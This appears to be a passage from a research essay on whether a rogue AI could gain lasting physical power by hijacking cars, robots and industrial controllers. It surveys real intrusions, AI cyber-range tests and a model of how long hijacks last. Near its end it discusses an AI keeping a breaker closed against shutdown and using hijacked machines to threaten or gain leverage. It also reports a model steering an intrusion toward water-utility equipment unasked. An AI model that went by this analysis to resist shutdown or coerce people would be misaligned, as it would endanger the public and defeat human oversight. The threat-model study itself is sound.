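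Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026), the industrial team of a Russian security company, warns that taxi, leasing and car-sharing firms still fit devices like this so they can stop a car remotely when someone doesn't pay.

Two larger incidents followed in early 2026. On Monday 26 January, an attack brought down the servers of Delta, a Russian company that sells smart car alarms. Owners couldn't unlock their cars or turn off their alarms. *Cyberattack cripples cars across Russia* (Cimpanu, 2026) adds that some engines would not start and that, according to local media, others jammed while people were driving. The reports of jamming may be wrong, but an engine failure at speed could kill someone. The Record says Delta's website and phone lines were still down on Tuesday, and the company was slow to restore backups because it feared further attacks.

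On 14 March attackers hit Intoxalock, an American company whose devices make a driver pass a breath test before the engine will start. The devices need regular calibration, which depends on the company's servers. BeyondMachines' *Intoxalock Cyberattack Strands Thousands of Drivers Across 46 States* reports that the attackers flooded the servers with traffic and that the company took systems offline to contain the threat. Drivers whose calibration fell due during the outage could not start their cars.

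Maimon and Robb (2026), in *The After-market Achilles' Heel*, report that about 150,000 devices were disabled for about eight days. That is far more than the "thousands" in other reports, and it may include every device the company had in use. If each device needs calibration every 60 days, about 20,000 would have come due during an eight-day outage. The company also offered 10-day extensions, which would have reduced the number disabled further.

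The attackers may not have sent a single command to a car in either case. Delta's alarms and Intoxalock's breath testers were designed to keep people out of cars, and some kept doing this when they lost contact with their servers. The Polish wind farms didn't need the grid operator's permission to keep running. An attacker can cause a lot of disruption by taking down the servers of machines that lock when they lose contact, but this doesn't let the attacker drive the cars.

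Remote locks can also stop people who physically have a machine from using it. In 2022 Russian troops reportedly stole tractors and combine harvesters from a dealership in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine, and took them to Chechnya. Someone had locked the machines remotely, and the thieves couldn't start them even though they had physical access, which a remote hacker lacks. With time and a good mechanic, they might have bypassed the lock, or at least sold the parts.

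### The fleet server

A modern connected machine usually opens its own connection to a server run by its maker or operator and keeps that connection open, whereas an exposed water controller accepts connections from anyone on the internet. When a passenger orders a robotaxi, the server checks the passenger's account, chooses a car and sends it the destination. The car's own computer then steers and brakes.

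The intruder's best target is therefore the server, or an account the server trusts. ThaiCERT's *As Vehicles Become Computers, Researchers Warn Ransomware Is Targeting Not Only Automakers* (2026) counts 494 publicly reported attacks on connected vehicles and related services in 2025. About 67% of them targeted cloud systems or the equipment that links cars to those systems.

Such a server may command many machines. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in June 2026 because they might drive into construction zones, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* by Miller (2026), a journalist, not the Jeep researcher. Uber and its partners began testing cars without safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area in November. They originally planned for at least 20,000 cars over six years, according to *Uber's Robotaxis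 Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area* (Gil, 2026).

There seems to be no public case of anyone hijacking a robotaxi or delivery robot. The closest events involved machines following ordinary instructions. *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos* (Hong, 2026) describes how 50 people ordered cars to the same dead-end street at the same moment. The cars blocked one another, and Waymo disabled rides until the next morning. Kaspersky ICS CERT mentions an attack on a taxi service that sent several dozen human drivers to one place and caused a traffic jam.

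In late August 2026, a group of delivery robots clogged a pavement in Chicago. Their operator, Coco, blamed a deployment error that made several of them change route at once as they left their station, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). An intruder on Coco's server could presumably cause the same thing on purpose and choose where it happened.

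The clearest example of how many machines a server can reach is the case of DJI's Romo robot vacuums. In early 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to drive his Romo with a PlayStation controller, so he used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with the company's servers. According to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch through their cameras, listen through their microphones and draw floor plans of strangers' homes.

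TechSpot reports that Azdoufal could also command the vacuums as if they were his own. Its headline figure of more than 10,000 probably includes other DJI devices. He had access to other people's machines but reported the flaw to journalists and says he didn't exploit it, so this wasn't an attack. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, points out that AI coding tools let people with less technical knowledge find flaws like this.

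With one login, Azdoufal reached almost a hundred times as many machines as CyberAv3ngers is known to have taken over in the United States in its 2023 campaign. DJI, which says it had found the flaw itself in late January, fixed it on all of them with two automatic updates on 8 and 10 February. Exposed water controllers can't be fixed centrally like this, so their owners have to secure them one by one.

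A company can cut access this quickly only if it notices the intruder and still controls its server. An intruder who had stolen an administrator's account would be harder to shut out than Azdoufal. The company could still turn the server off, and past cases suggest that it would. Waymo stopped rides because of a traffic jam, and Intoxalock took systems offline even though its customers needed them to start their cars.

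To survive a shutdown, an intruder would have to install software on the machines that made them ignore the company's commands. An account that can set destinations may not be able to install it, since careful makers have their vehicles reject software without the company's digital signature.

### Robots that could infect one another

Some robot makers have been less careful. In September 2025 two researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, disclosed a flaw in several robots made by Unitree, a Chinese company that sells robot dogs and humanoids. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, an intruder close enough to connect by short-range radio could gain complete control of a robot. The hijacked robot could then automatically find and take over others nearby.

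Makris also said that an intruder could secretly stop the robot from accepting new software. Blocking updates would matter more for lasting control than the infection itself, because it would prevent the kind of remote repair that DJI carried out. The pair's published example only restarted the robot.

Unitree stopped answering the researchers in July. After they published their findings, the company said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Makris was also worried about Nottinghamshire Police in England, who were testing one of the affected robot dogs. He said they had ignored his warning.

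A third researcher, Olivier Laflamme, found a different way into Unitree's G1 humanoid in 2026, after about three months of work. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, reports that this attack could also pass from robot to robot, though Laflamme tried it on only two machines in the same room. An infection that travels by short-range radio could spread through a warehouse with dozens of robots, but would die out quickly in a city where each robot is in a different laboratory.

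Unitree was quicker to respond this time and paid Laflamme for his work. The company could fix part of the flaw on its server for every robot at once, but the rest was in the robots and needed new software. The table compares this case with others. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes two of them, one involving Shark home vacuums and the other the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces and security teams use.

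| Machine | What the flaw allowed | How the maker closed it |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo vacuum | One login could reach nearly 7,000 machines | Automatic updates on 8 and 10 February 2026 |
| Shark vacuums | One vacuum's credentials could command others | Change on the maker's server, by 20 July 2026 |
| Kia cars | Anyone with a licence plate number could unlock and start the car | Fix by Kia in about two months |
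| Unitree G1 humanoid | A nearby intruder could take full control | Server change in July 2026, robot software on 1 September |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | Anyone on the robot's own Wi-Fi could steer it and cut off its operator | No fix reported by early December 2026 |

The Vision 60 is the most troubling of these because an intruder could stop the real operator from taking back control of a walking robot. Another flaw would let an intruder join a session unnoticed while the operator was still driving. Exploiting either flaw requires access to the robot's local network, so an AI on a distant server would first need a hijacked computer or an accomplice near the robot.

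A group of researchers linked to the DEF CON hacker conference launched a database of robot flaws on 2 December 2026. Modern Robotics reports that, of 255 records specific to robots, about two-thirds described flaws that an attacker could use over a network without logging in. Only half had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% for AI software. Attackers have not necessarily used the unfixed flaws, and the group stresses that its estimates of physical danger are its own analysis.

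The known malicious hijackings of robots involve household machines. In 2024 intruders reportedly took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American homes, drove them around and shouted insults through their speakers. This frightened the families, but most of the harm came from the insults rather than the robots' movement.

In a 2026 demonstration, Azdoufal, who had previously worked on vacuums, gained access to what appeared to be the whole active fleet of 68,000 Eiliko toy robots. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes how he altered the memory of a reporter's robot, which then told her that her parents had died in a car accident. Many of the fleet's users are children. A talking toy might be more useful to an AI that wanted to influence people than a stronger robot that can't hold a conversation.

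### Before the battery runs out

A hijacked humanoid that can walk for two hours at one metre a second could cover 7.2 kilometres before its battery ran out and it needed a charger. It would first have to get out of the building, past people who know that it doesn't normally leave. The G1 costs about $20,000, so its owner would want to recover it, and it weighs about 40 kilograms, so two adults could probably carry it.

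An intruder could do harm well before the battery ran out. Laflamme warns that someone who controlled a G1 could turn off its collision detection and let it run into a child. The robot could also film a workplace or damage equipment.

The more important risk may be hijacked robots doing small jobs inside a building. A robot already on site might be able to turn a controller's key switch or plug in a memory stick, as unwitting contractors did for the attackers at Natanz. The intruder would need to control the robot for only a few minutes. Few plants with machinery worth attacking keep a humanoid robot near it today, but that could change quickly.

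People disagree about whether such a robot has good enough hands. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum, argued in a blog post that today's humanoids will not learn to be dexterous, however much investors spend on training them. A hijacker could bring better software than the maker's, but it would have to use the hands that came with the robot. Some tasks, such as turning a key, take much less dexterity than others, such as repairing a pump.

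A fleet of robotaxis has plenty of energy, so how far hijacked cars could travel depends on how quickly the company responds. If an intruder took over 4,000 cars and the company cut them off after ten minutes, each could travel 5 kilometres at 30 kilometres an hour. Together they would cover 20,000 kilometres, but none would be more than 5 kilometres from where it started.

Ten minutes might be enough to cause a serious jam. Hong says Waymo operates in 11 major US cities, so each would have about 360 cars if the fleet were split evenly. If the hijacker stopped them all at busy junctions and left them unable to restart, 20 tow trucks moving two cars an hour each would need nine hours to clear a city. Ambulances might not get through, and passengers could be trapped or hurt. This would be one of the worst disruptions a hijacker could cause with vehicles, but it would end the hijacker's access.

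Delivery robots are slower and easier to pick up, but they can already find their own way to an address, which solves much of a hijacker's problem. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, reports that remote staff step in when a robot gets stuck, and that one person may watch 20 or more. At that ratio, a thousand robots would need about 50 people. An AI could do that work itself. If it diverted one robot in twenty, a busy employee might not notice for a while, though the customer waiting for the delivery would notice sooner.

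The robot vacuum is the only one of these machines that could keep working for an intruder for years. It returns to its dock to recharge, and its owner pays for the electricity and changes the filter. An intruder who only watched through the camera might never give the owner a reason to check it. But a vacuum can't open a door or climb the stairs, so an intruder could use it for almost nothing except cleaning and spying.

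More capable machines are generally harder to hijack without anyone noticing. An altered program in a pump controller can go unnoticed inside a cabinet for months, while a hijacked car or humanoid robot operates in view of people who expect it to be somewhere else. Its maker also often records where it goes.

An intruder would be most likely to succeed with small diversions. One empty robotaxi from a fleet of 4,000 could carry a parcel across town at three in the morning, and if the intruder could also alter the trip records, the company might never find out. But an AI with a stolen or borrowed account could do the same thing by booking the car and paying the fare.

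## Attacks on control systems carried out with AI

People chose the targets and carried out the attacks at Aliquippa, Lviv and Natanz, and how much they achieved depended heavily on what they knew. A rogue AI would have to supply that knowledge itself. The evidence on whether it could is recent and comes mainly from one real intrusion at a Mexican water utility and a series of laboratory tests.

### What researchers expected in 2020

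*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) forecast how machine learning would change attacks on industrial equipment. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published it in November 2020, when AI could not yet write much useful code. Cary and Cebul expected machine learning to help advanced attackers fail less often, but "not improve the operations of less sophisticated attackers".

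Cary and Cebul reasoned that an attacker needs both a hacker's skills and an industrial engineer's knowledge. Two factories that make the same product may have very different control systems, so the attacker has to study each one. Some attackers had spent as long as seven months inside a target before acting. The AI that Cary and Cebul had in mind would learn from a plant's own records of sensor readings and commands, and attackers would use it to rehearse. Beginners would benefit little, because they would first have to break deep into the plant's systems to get the records.

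Attackers now mostly use a different kind of AI, the large language model. It learns from an enormous amount of text, presumably including equipment manuals and programming guides, before anyone uses it against a target. A beginner can use one by typing a request.

### The intrusion in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. Researchers at the security company Gambit recovered material from the campaign and asked Dragos to examine the part about the water and drainage utility of Monterrey, a large city in northern Mexico. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 recovered items, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

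The intruder used commercial AI models. Anthropic's Claude planned much of the intrusion and did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish. Claude revised its tools whenever something failed. The techniques were well known, but Dragos judges that Claude did days or weeks of development in hours.

In January the intruder got into the utility's office network and told Claude to find out what was on it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between office computers and the equipment that runs a physical process. Claude recognised what the gateway was for, rated it a valuable target and suggested a way in. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, the intruder had not asked Claude to look for industrial equipment. Dragos saw no sign that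 the intruder knew much about such equipment.

The intruder had asked for a broad survey of a water utility's computers, and a link to the pumps is one of the most valuable things such a survey could find. Claude did not set out by itself to attack a water supply. But a data thief with no industrial experience might well have overlooked the gateway, not knowing what it was. Claude found it within hours of getting access to the network, and Dragos says the same work takes considerably longer by hand.

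The gateway's login page required only a password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation and made two rounds of automated guesses, all of which failed. The intruder went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the control systems or observed their operation.

The intruder had products from two of the world's leading AI companies but failed to guess the password in Monterrey. The guesses included default passwords, like the one that gave attackers access to Unitronics controllers in 2023, so someone had presumably changed the default.

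A correct guess would have opened a web page for monitoring and controlling industrial equipment, where the intruder could have viewed the process and perhaps changed settings. Neither Dragos nor SecurityWeek describes what the gateway was connected to or what limits it imposed, so it isn't clear how close the intruder came to affecting the water supply.

WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) concludes that AI is letting more people target industrial equipment, though it is not yet giving them new techniques. If so, Cary and Cebul were wrong about less skilled attackers, at least for the stages of an attack up to reaching a login page.

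Dragos also tried to calm fears of AI attacking plants by itself, saying it was not seeing this. In Monterrey, a person set the tasks and decided what to do when the guesses failed. Since then, people have been handing more of the work in cyberattacks generally to AI. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) covers an FBI notice of 5 December. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that people still direct the attacks, but their involvement can be limited.

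### Scripts for attacking Siemens controllers

In the August 2026 warning about Siemens controllers, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and other US agencies said that unidentified hackers were using AI to write scripts for attacking these controllers, which the energy, water and farming industries use. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) reports that the hackers were looking for exposed controllers in the United States and developing ways to exploit known flaws in them. The agencies said AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to do this.

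Greig reports no physical effects. The agencies called the activity "an active threat" and listed accidents and damaged equipment among the possible consequences, but they described only reconnaissance and preparation. Greig doesn't explain how the agencies could tell that AI had written the scripts.

Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security company Frenos, told Greig that this was the first half of an operation meant to have physical effects, and that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done". How easy the second half is depends on the effect. Locking an owner out of a controller is easy, as the July attacks on American water utilities showed. But the intruders in Poland spent a week exploring a heating plant and still could not connect to some of its motor drives.

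### Cooling Tower

Real intrusions show what people have tried to do with AI, which may be much less than it can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses cyber ranges to measure their ability to attack networks. These are simulated networks in which an AI agent (a model that can use tools and take many steps by itself) has to carry out a whole attack. One range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

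The Cooling Tower range has seven steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The agent must get through ordinary IT systems before it can attack the industrial controls. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that experts build each range as a chain of hosts and weaknesses, and that the agent starts with access to the network.

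The first well-known failure was by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* cautions that the model got stuck on the IT sections, so its failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed in the same way. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which was the first model to succeed, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

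| Model | Date | Result on Cooling Tower | Where it got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | Not completed | IT steps |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Not completed | IT steps |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | AISI doesn't say where the other seven failed |

The number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. The newer Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulation of an attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, twice its success rate on the seven-step Cooling Tower.

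No later score on Cooling Tower seems to be public, and the one from May is probably out of date. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a leading model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both then exceeded that trend.

The danger of a three-in-ten success rate depends on whether the attacker needs to hit a particular target. An attacker with ten similar targets and a 30% chance at each would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. AISI puts the cost of a full-length run at only about $85 for the leading Claude models of late 2025 and early 2026, and at $1.19 for a less capable Chinese model. But an attacker who wants one particular plant may get only one or two attempts before the owner notices.

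AISI's simulated ranges at that time had no defensive software and no staff trying to stop the intruder, and agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. A real plant may also have faults that the simulation's builders didn't include, such as a sticking valve, a sensor that reads two degrees high, or wiring that doesn't match the drawings. An agent completes the range by reaching the end of the chain once, so its score doesn't measure whether it could keep control of the equipment for a week while the owner tried to take it back.

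### Finding equipment and getting in

AI has helped only modestly in finding controllers on the public internet, because scanning services already list them. It helps more inside a network, where a gateway like Monterrey's sits among ordinary office computers. In *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026), Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin said that AI agents can already explore systems and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily setting off security alerts.

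AI might also help identify what each controller is attached to, which scans do not reveal. An agent could read the labels on an operator screen, compare them with public records and work out that a controller runs a town's only well rather than a fountain. A language model should be good at this because it is mostly reading, but no published test seems to have measured it.

The improvement in getting past security is much better documented. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than its earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, *AI models crack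 AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

The network had automated security software, but nobody was watching it. A mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally limit what the models will do for hackers. A rogue AI running outside its developer's control might not have those safeguards either.

Zero Energy contains no industrial equipment, but it is relevant because the models that failed at Cooling Tower in April got stuck on IT, where newer models have improved most visibly.

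This changes little for many small water utilities, since their controllers already accept commands from anyone who can reach them. Larger companies have more to lose because they often depend on keeping intruders out of the office network, or at least on intruders needing months to get any further. They can use the same models to look for weaknesses before attackers do, but someone then has to fix those weaknesses, which may mean stopping the plant.

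Attackers who can't use the newest commercial models can still use open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Users can often remove the safeguards from these models. In July 2026 AISI found that the best of them were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI warned that it could not predict from this result whether open-weight models would match the sudden improvement in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

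### Understanding a particular plant

Once inside a control system, an attacker has to learn what each command does. Stuxnet's makers, for example, needed to know the Natanz plant down to individual valves. AI seems to have made this work much faster when the information is available.

Researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had Claude reproduce attacks on a model water treatment plant that combined computers with a physical process. The laboratory estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic. The researchers had already built software that turned plain-language requests into actions on the network, so some of the time saved came from their preparation.

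The consultancy Booz Allen tested AI agents on unfamiliar industrial systems in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios and adapted when something blocked them. Starting from a break-in at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, notes that they also manipulated physical equipment. A real plant would usually have more to explore than a laboratory, but the gap between 16 minutes and the week spent in the Polish heating plant is too wide for that alone to explain.

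Results on planning are more mixed. Frenos, Proctor's company, gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to achieve a given objective. Three models produced successful plans in about 90% of attempts, Sabin reports. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 18 to 32%. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36%, and the best American one in 5%.

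Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't check whether the weaker ones lacked the skill or refused to help. The models in this test only drew up plans, although the headline of Sabin's article is about hacking power and water systems. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a separate report that Claude could help hackers develop strategies against controllers used by water utilities.

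The researchers in these tests supplied either the equipment or the information about it. A rogue AI would have to steal the information, and some of what it needed might not exist in any file. Suppose it copied the whole program from the controller of the made-up tank on the hill, deleted the safety logic and started the pump, expecting an overflow. The float switch would still stop the pump, and the program would have contained no sign of the switch. A well-informed AI might guess that the switch existed, but it couldn't tell how high it was or whether it still worked.

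Attackers can sometimes succeed without fully understanding a control system. Cary and Cebul write that the malware behind the 2016 blackout in Kyiv identified some of its targets by guessing the names of devices on the network. The malware cut the power for a few hours but failed to disable the grid's protective equipment. An AI agent should guess better than a fixed program because it can read each reply before trying again. It might still achieve only something crude, such as switching a device off.

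### Causing a chosen effect unnoticed

There seems to be no public case of AI making a machine do something specific while its owner suspected nothing. The tests hardly cover this scenario either, because neither Booz Allen's laboratory nor AISI's ranges had an owner to deceive.

Even skilled attackers can reveal themselves at this stage by accidentally shutting down a plant. Cary and Cebul mention malware that could gather information about industrial networks and reportedly triggered an emergency shutdown by accident at a plant in 2014. In 2017, attackers tried to take over the safety controllers at a Saudi oil and gas plant, but an error in their code made the safety system shut the plant down.

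Such mistakes matter more for an AI because much of its speed comes from trial and error. In Monterrey, Claude could write a tool, see it fail and repair it, and each failure had little consequence. Testing a command on a working boiler is riskier, because the boiler may shut down and an engineer may come to investigate. Sabin points out that industrial systems can be so sensitive to unexpected messages that even a failed attack may disrupt them. Experiments are also slow when the process is slow. An AI testing how the tank on the hill responded to its pump would have to wait most of an hour for the water to rise a metre, however quickly it could think.

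A rogue AI could learn a good deal by watching a system without changing anything. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that "AI doesn't have the problem with patience". A person would find it tedious to monitor a pump for six months to learn when staff visit and which alarms they ignore. An AI could do this at many sites at once, if it could stay connected and pay for its computing.

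An attacker could then rehearse the attack on a model built from the plant's records, as Cary and Cebul predicted in 2020. This would allow trial and error without the risk of testing on the plant itself, but the model would be unreliable for conditions the plant had never been in, which are the ones a saboteur wants to create. No attacker is publicly known to have done this.

Two other predictions in the same forecast have also not come true in any publicly known case. Cary and Cebul expected attackers to train models to produce false sensor readings that caused a plant to damage itself, and to use machine learning to fool the software that some plants run to spot unusual behaviour. Attackers may not have needed machine learning, since simple false readings were enough in Lviv and replayed ones were enough at Natanz. More convincing fakes are worth making only for plants where people or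 software check whether the readings make sense, and many small utilities have nobody to do that.

AI has already helped beginners find industrial equipment, so the forecast was wrong about them, but it may still be right about precise sabotage. If an AI-run attack of that kind had succeeded, the owner might have blamed worn parts, as the engineers at Natanz apparently did.

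## Whether hijacked machines can give lasting power

The table compares the main cases on four of the five questions set out at the start. It leaves out the fifth, whether the intruder gained productive use of anything, because the answer is no in every case.

| Case | What physically changed | How long | What ended it | What the intruder still held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muleshoe | A tank overflowed | Two hours at most | Staff disconnected the machine | Nothing known |
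| Bremanger | A floodgate opened | Four hours | Authorities noticed | Nothing known |
| Aliquippa | One pump stopped | Not public, probably short | An alarm, then manual control | Nothing known |
| Erris | About 160 to 180 homes lost water | Up to two days | The scheme bypassed the controller | Nothing known |
| Braham | A water plant stopped | About two hours | Staff restarted the plant | Probably nothing |
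| Unnamed US site, 2026 | Equipment lost its safety limits but kept running | Not public | Investigators found the altered program | Probably a copy of the program |
| Lviv | Heating went off | Thirteen hours to almost two days | The utility restored its controllers | Nothing known |
| German office building | Lights and heating lost automatic control | Several weeks | Researchers recovered the password | Nothing known |
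| Iranian steelworks | Molten steel spilled and caught fire | Not known | Not clear | Stolen company data |
| Polish wind and solar farms | Controllers broke, but power kept flowing | Probably days to weeks | Repairs | Little, since the intruders wrecked their own way in |
| Small Polish heating plant | A turbine stopped | Hours | Staff reset the controllers | Nothing known |
| Maroochy Shire | Pumps failed and sewage spilled | Eight weeks to three months | Police arrested the intruder | Nothing |
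| Natanz | Centrifuges broke | Up to three years | An antivirus company found the malware | Code that the attackers could no longer adjust |
| Littleton | Nothing | About 300 days | The FBI warned the utility | Data about the control network |
| Texas Auto Center | Over 100 cars would not start | Up to a month of access | New passwords and an arrest | Nothing known |

The duration given for Littleton is how long the intruders had access, while the one for the German office building is how long the controls stayed broken.

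### The argument that hijacking only disrupts

These cases support a general argument that an intruder can get disruption from other people's machines and nothing more. It has four premises:

1. Visible effects prompt the owner to discover the intruder.
2. The owner holds the site and the power switch, and can usually run the equipment by hand.
3. A controller does one fixed job.
4. Production needs materials, maintenance and people.

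If all this is right, an intruder soon loses any machine it uses, so it can keep one only by doing little with it. The premises hold for most machines today, but each has exceptions.

Owners can notice a malfunction without realising that it is an attack. Engineers at Maroochy Shire blamed a bad installation for weeks, and those at Natanz apparently blamed their centrifuges. Even an obvious attack may not reveal who is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American policy research organisation. In the scenario, someone had seized vehicles, drones, robots and utility controls, and 26 people had died in Los Angeles. Fifty participants, about a third of them current or former officials, advised a fictional president. They wanted to prepare for a wider conflict if China was responsible, but wanted China's help to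 lock down networks if a rogue AI was. They saw these responses as incompatible, so a wrong guess could have given the AI more time.

That weakens a national response, but it matters much less at a pump station, where a caretaker can unplug the modem whoever the intruder is.

An owner has the most control over a site when the equipment is small. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that the usual argument for an off switch assumes that people can identify the danger in time, that they can reach the components responsible, and that switching those off won't create a greater hazard. All three assumptions usually hold for a hijacked water pump. The third may fail for a gas network in January, when the owner has the legal right to shut the system down but no acceptable way to do it.

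Staffing also limits manual operation. A town with three water workers can run one pump station by hand indefinitely, but not twenty at once. Participants in the RAND exercise doubted that the United States could carry out a widespread shutdown of vulnerable machines, and they didn't know which machines to start with.

Even if a hijacked machine can do only one fixed job, that job may be one the AI needs. A power station can only make electricity, which a data centre needs to run. But as long as the grid operator is willing to supply the data centre, paying the bill is easier than hijacking the station. Hijacking would help only if the operator decided to cut the data centre off. The AI might then keep a breaker closed despite remote commands to open it, until someone drove to the substation and opened it by hand.

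*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites Stuxnet as evidence that software can act directly on physical systems even when nobody controlling it has physical access. Stuxnet does show this, but it could only make centrifuges do their usual job badly. A hijacked factory would be a better example of lasting power, because its controllers work together to make something. AI agents take over factories in the second half of the RAND exercise, but Smith and colleagues wrote that into the scenario to see how people would react, so it isn't evidence that an AI could do it.

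A hijacked factory would also stop when its deliveries stopped. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that much of the knowledge that keeps power grids and chip plants running is in engineers' heads. An AI that killed those engineers would destroy the system that sustains it. But it could leave them alive and pay them, and it could hire, trick or threaten drivers and mechanics.

This reply shows that a rogue AI might gain lasting physical power, but that power would come from money and people. The hijacked machines would contribute little beyond whatever they helped the AI steal.

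### Captures and holds

Could an AI make up for short holds by taking a great many machines? The number it has at any moment is the rate of capture multiplied by the average time it keeps each one, a relation that queueing theorists call Little's law:

machines held = captures per month × average hold in months

Suppose an AI captures 100 controllers a month, slightly fewer than the number of American water systems CISA counted as targets in July 2026.

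| Average hold | Where the figure comes from | Machines held at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | The stoppage in Braham | 0.3 |
| 5 days | Made-up middle case | 17 |
| 300 days | The intrusion at Littleton | 1,000 |

An AI that loses each hijacked machine after two hours usually has none, while one that keeps each machine for 300 days builds up to a thousand over ten months. How long the AI can keep each machine therefore matters as much as its skill at breaking in.

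An AI could try to compensate with speed. If it kept each machine for two hours, it would need to capture 100 every hour to control 200 at once. At that rate it would run out of new targets in about a month, since the first section put the number of exposed sites in the world very roughly at 66,000 to 75,000. After that it would have to retake machines whose owners had already removed it once.

The formula also assumes that defenders never learn. If publicity halved the number of captures every month, from 100 to 50 to 25 and so on, the AI would capture only 200 machines in all, however long it kept each one. Exposure rose slightly in the two years after the Unitronics campaign, which suggests that defenders would learn more slowly than this. But an attack that went on for months would presumably get more attention than one that stopped.

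Two other simplifications make the formula too favourable to the intruder. It treats each loss as a separate event, but an intruder who relies on a shared weakness can lose a whole collection of machines at once. DJI, for example, closed off thousands of vacuums with two updates. The formula also counts every machine equally, although one gas compressor is worth more to an intruder than a thousand ornamental fountains.

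However, an AI that saved up its break-ins and used them all on one night could have 100 machines at once for two hours, even if it averaged only 0.3 machines over the month. The Minnesota intruders did something like this over two days. Such a burst is no use for making anything, but it could be enough for a threat or a distraction.

The 300-day figure deserves the most suspicion as evidence of lasting power, because the intruders at Littleton didn't operate any equipment. An AI couldn't keep access that long while also causing an overflow like the one at Muleshoe, because operators would notice the overflow and shut it out.

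### Threats, diversions and deterring a shutdown

An AI might use hijacked machines without producing anything with them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that a misaligned AI could seek bargaining leverage by hacking into critical systems. Even a pump that does only one fixed job can provide leverage, because the AI only has to threaten to stop it.

The AI can make a threat of sabotage believable by announcing when it will stop a particular pump and then doing so. But owners of similar equipment can then start unplugging it without waiting to learn whether it has been hijacked. If they disconnected a tenth of the remaining hijacked controllers each day, the AI would lose half of its controllers in a week and 96% in a month.

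Some access would last longer. *Cyber C2* (2024), a paper on military cyber operations, disputes the common assumption that all such access is equally short-lived, because industrial equipment often connects only intermittently, is hard to reach and runs unusual software. These traits delay cleaning a device more than disconnecting it, so the threat would remain effective mainly against owners who can't disconnect.

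The AI's chance of success also depends on what it demands. Companies often pay ransomware gangs a modest sum to get back to work, but governments are harder to coerce. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), which is about nuclear weapons, notes that forcing a target to do something is generally harder than deterring it, because everyone can see that the target gave in. An owner who pays also has no assurance that the AI won't return with another demand. Attacks that make the public suffer may harden its will to resist, according to *Staring Down the Digital Fulda Gap* (2021). That paper is about foreign governments, but people would hardly be more forgiving of a rogue AI.

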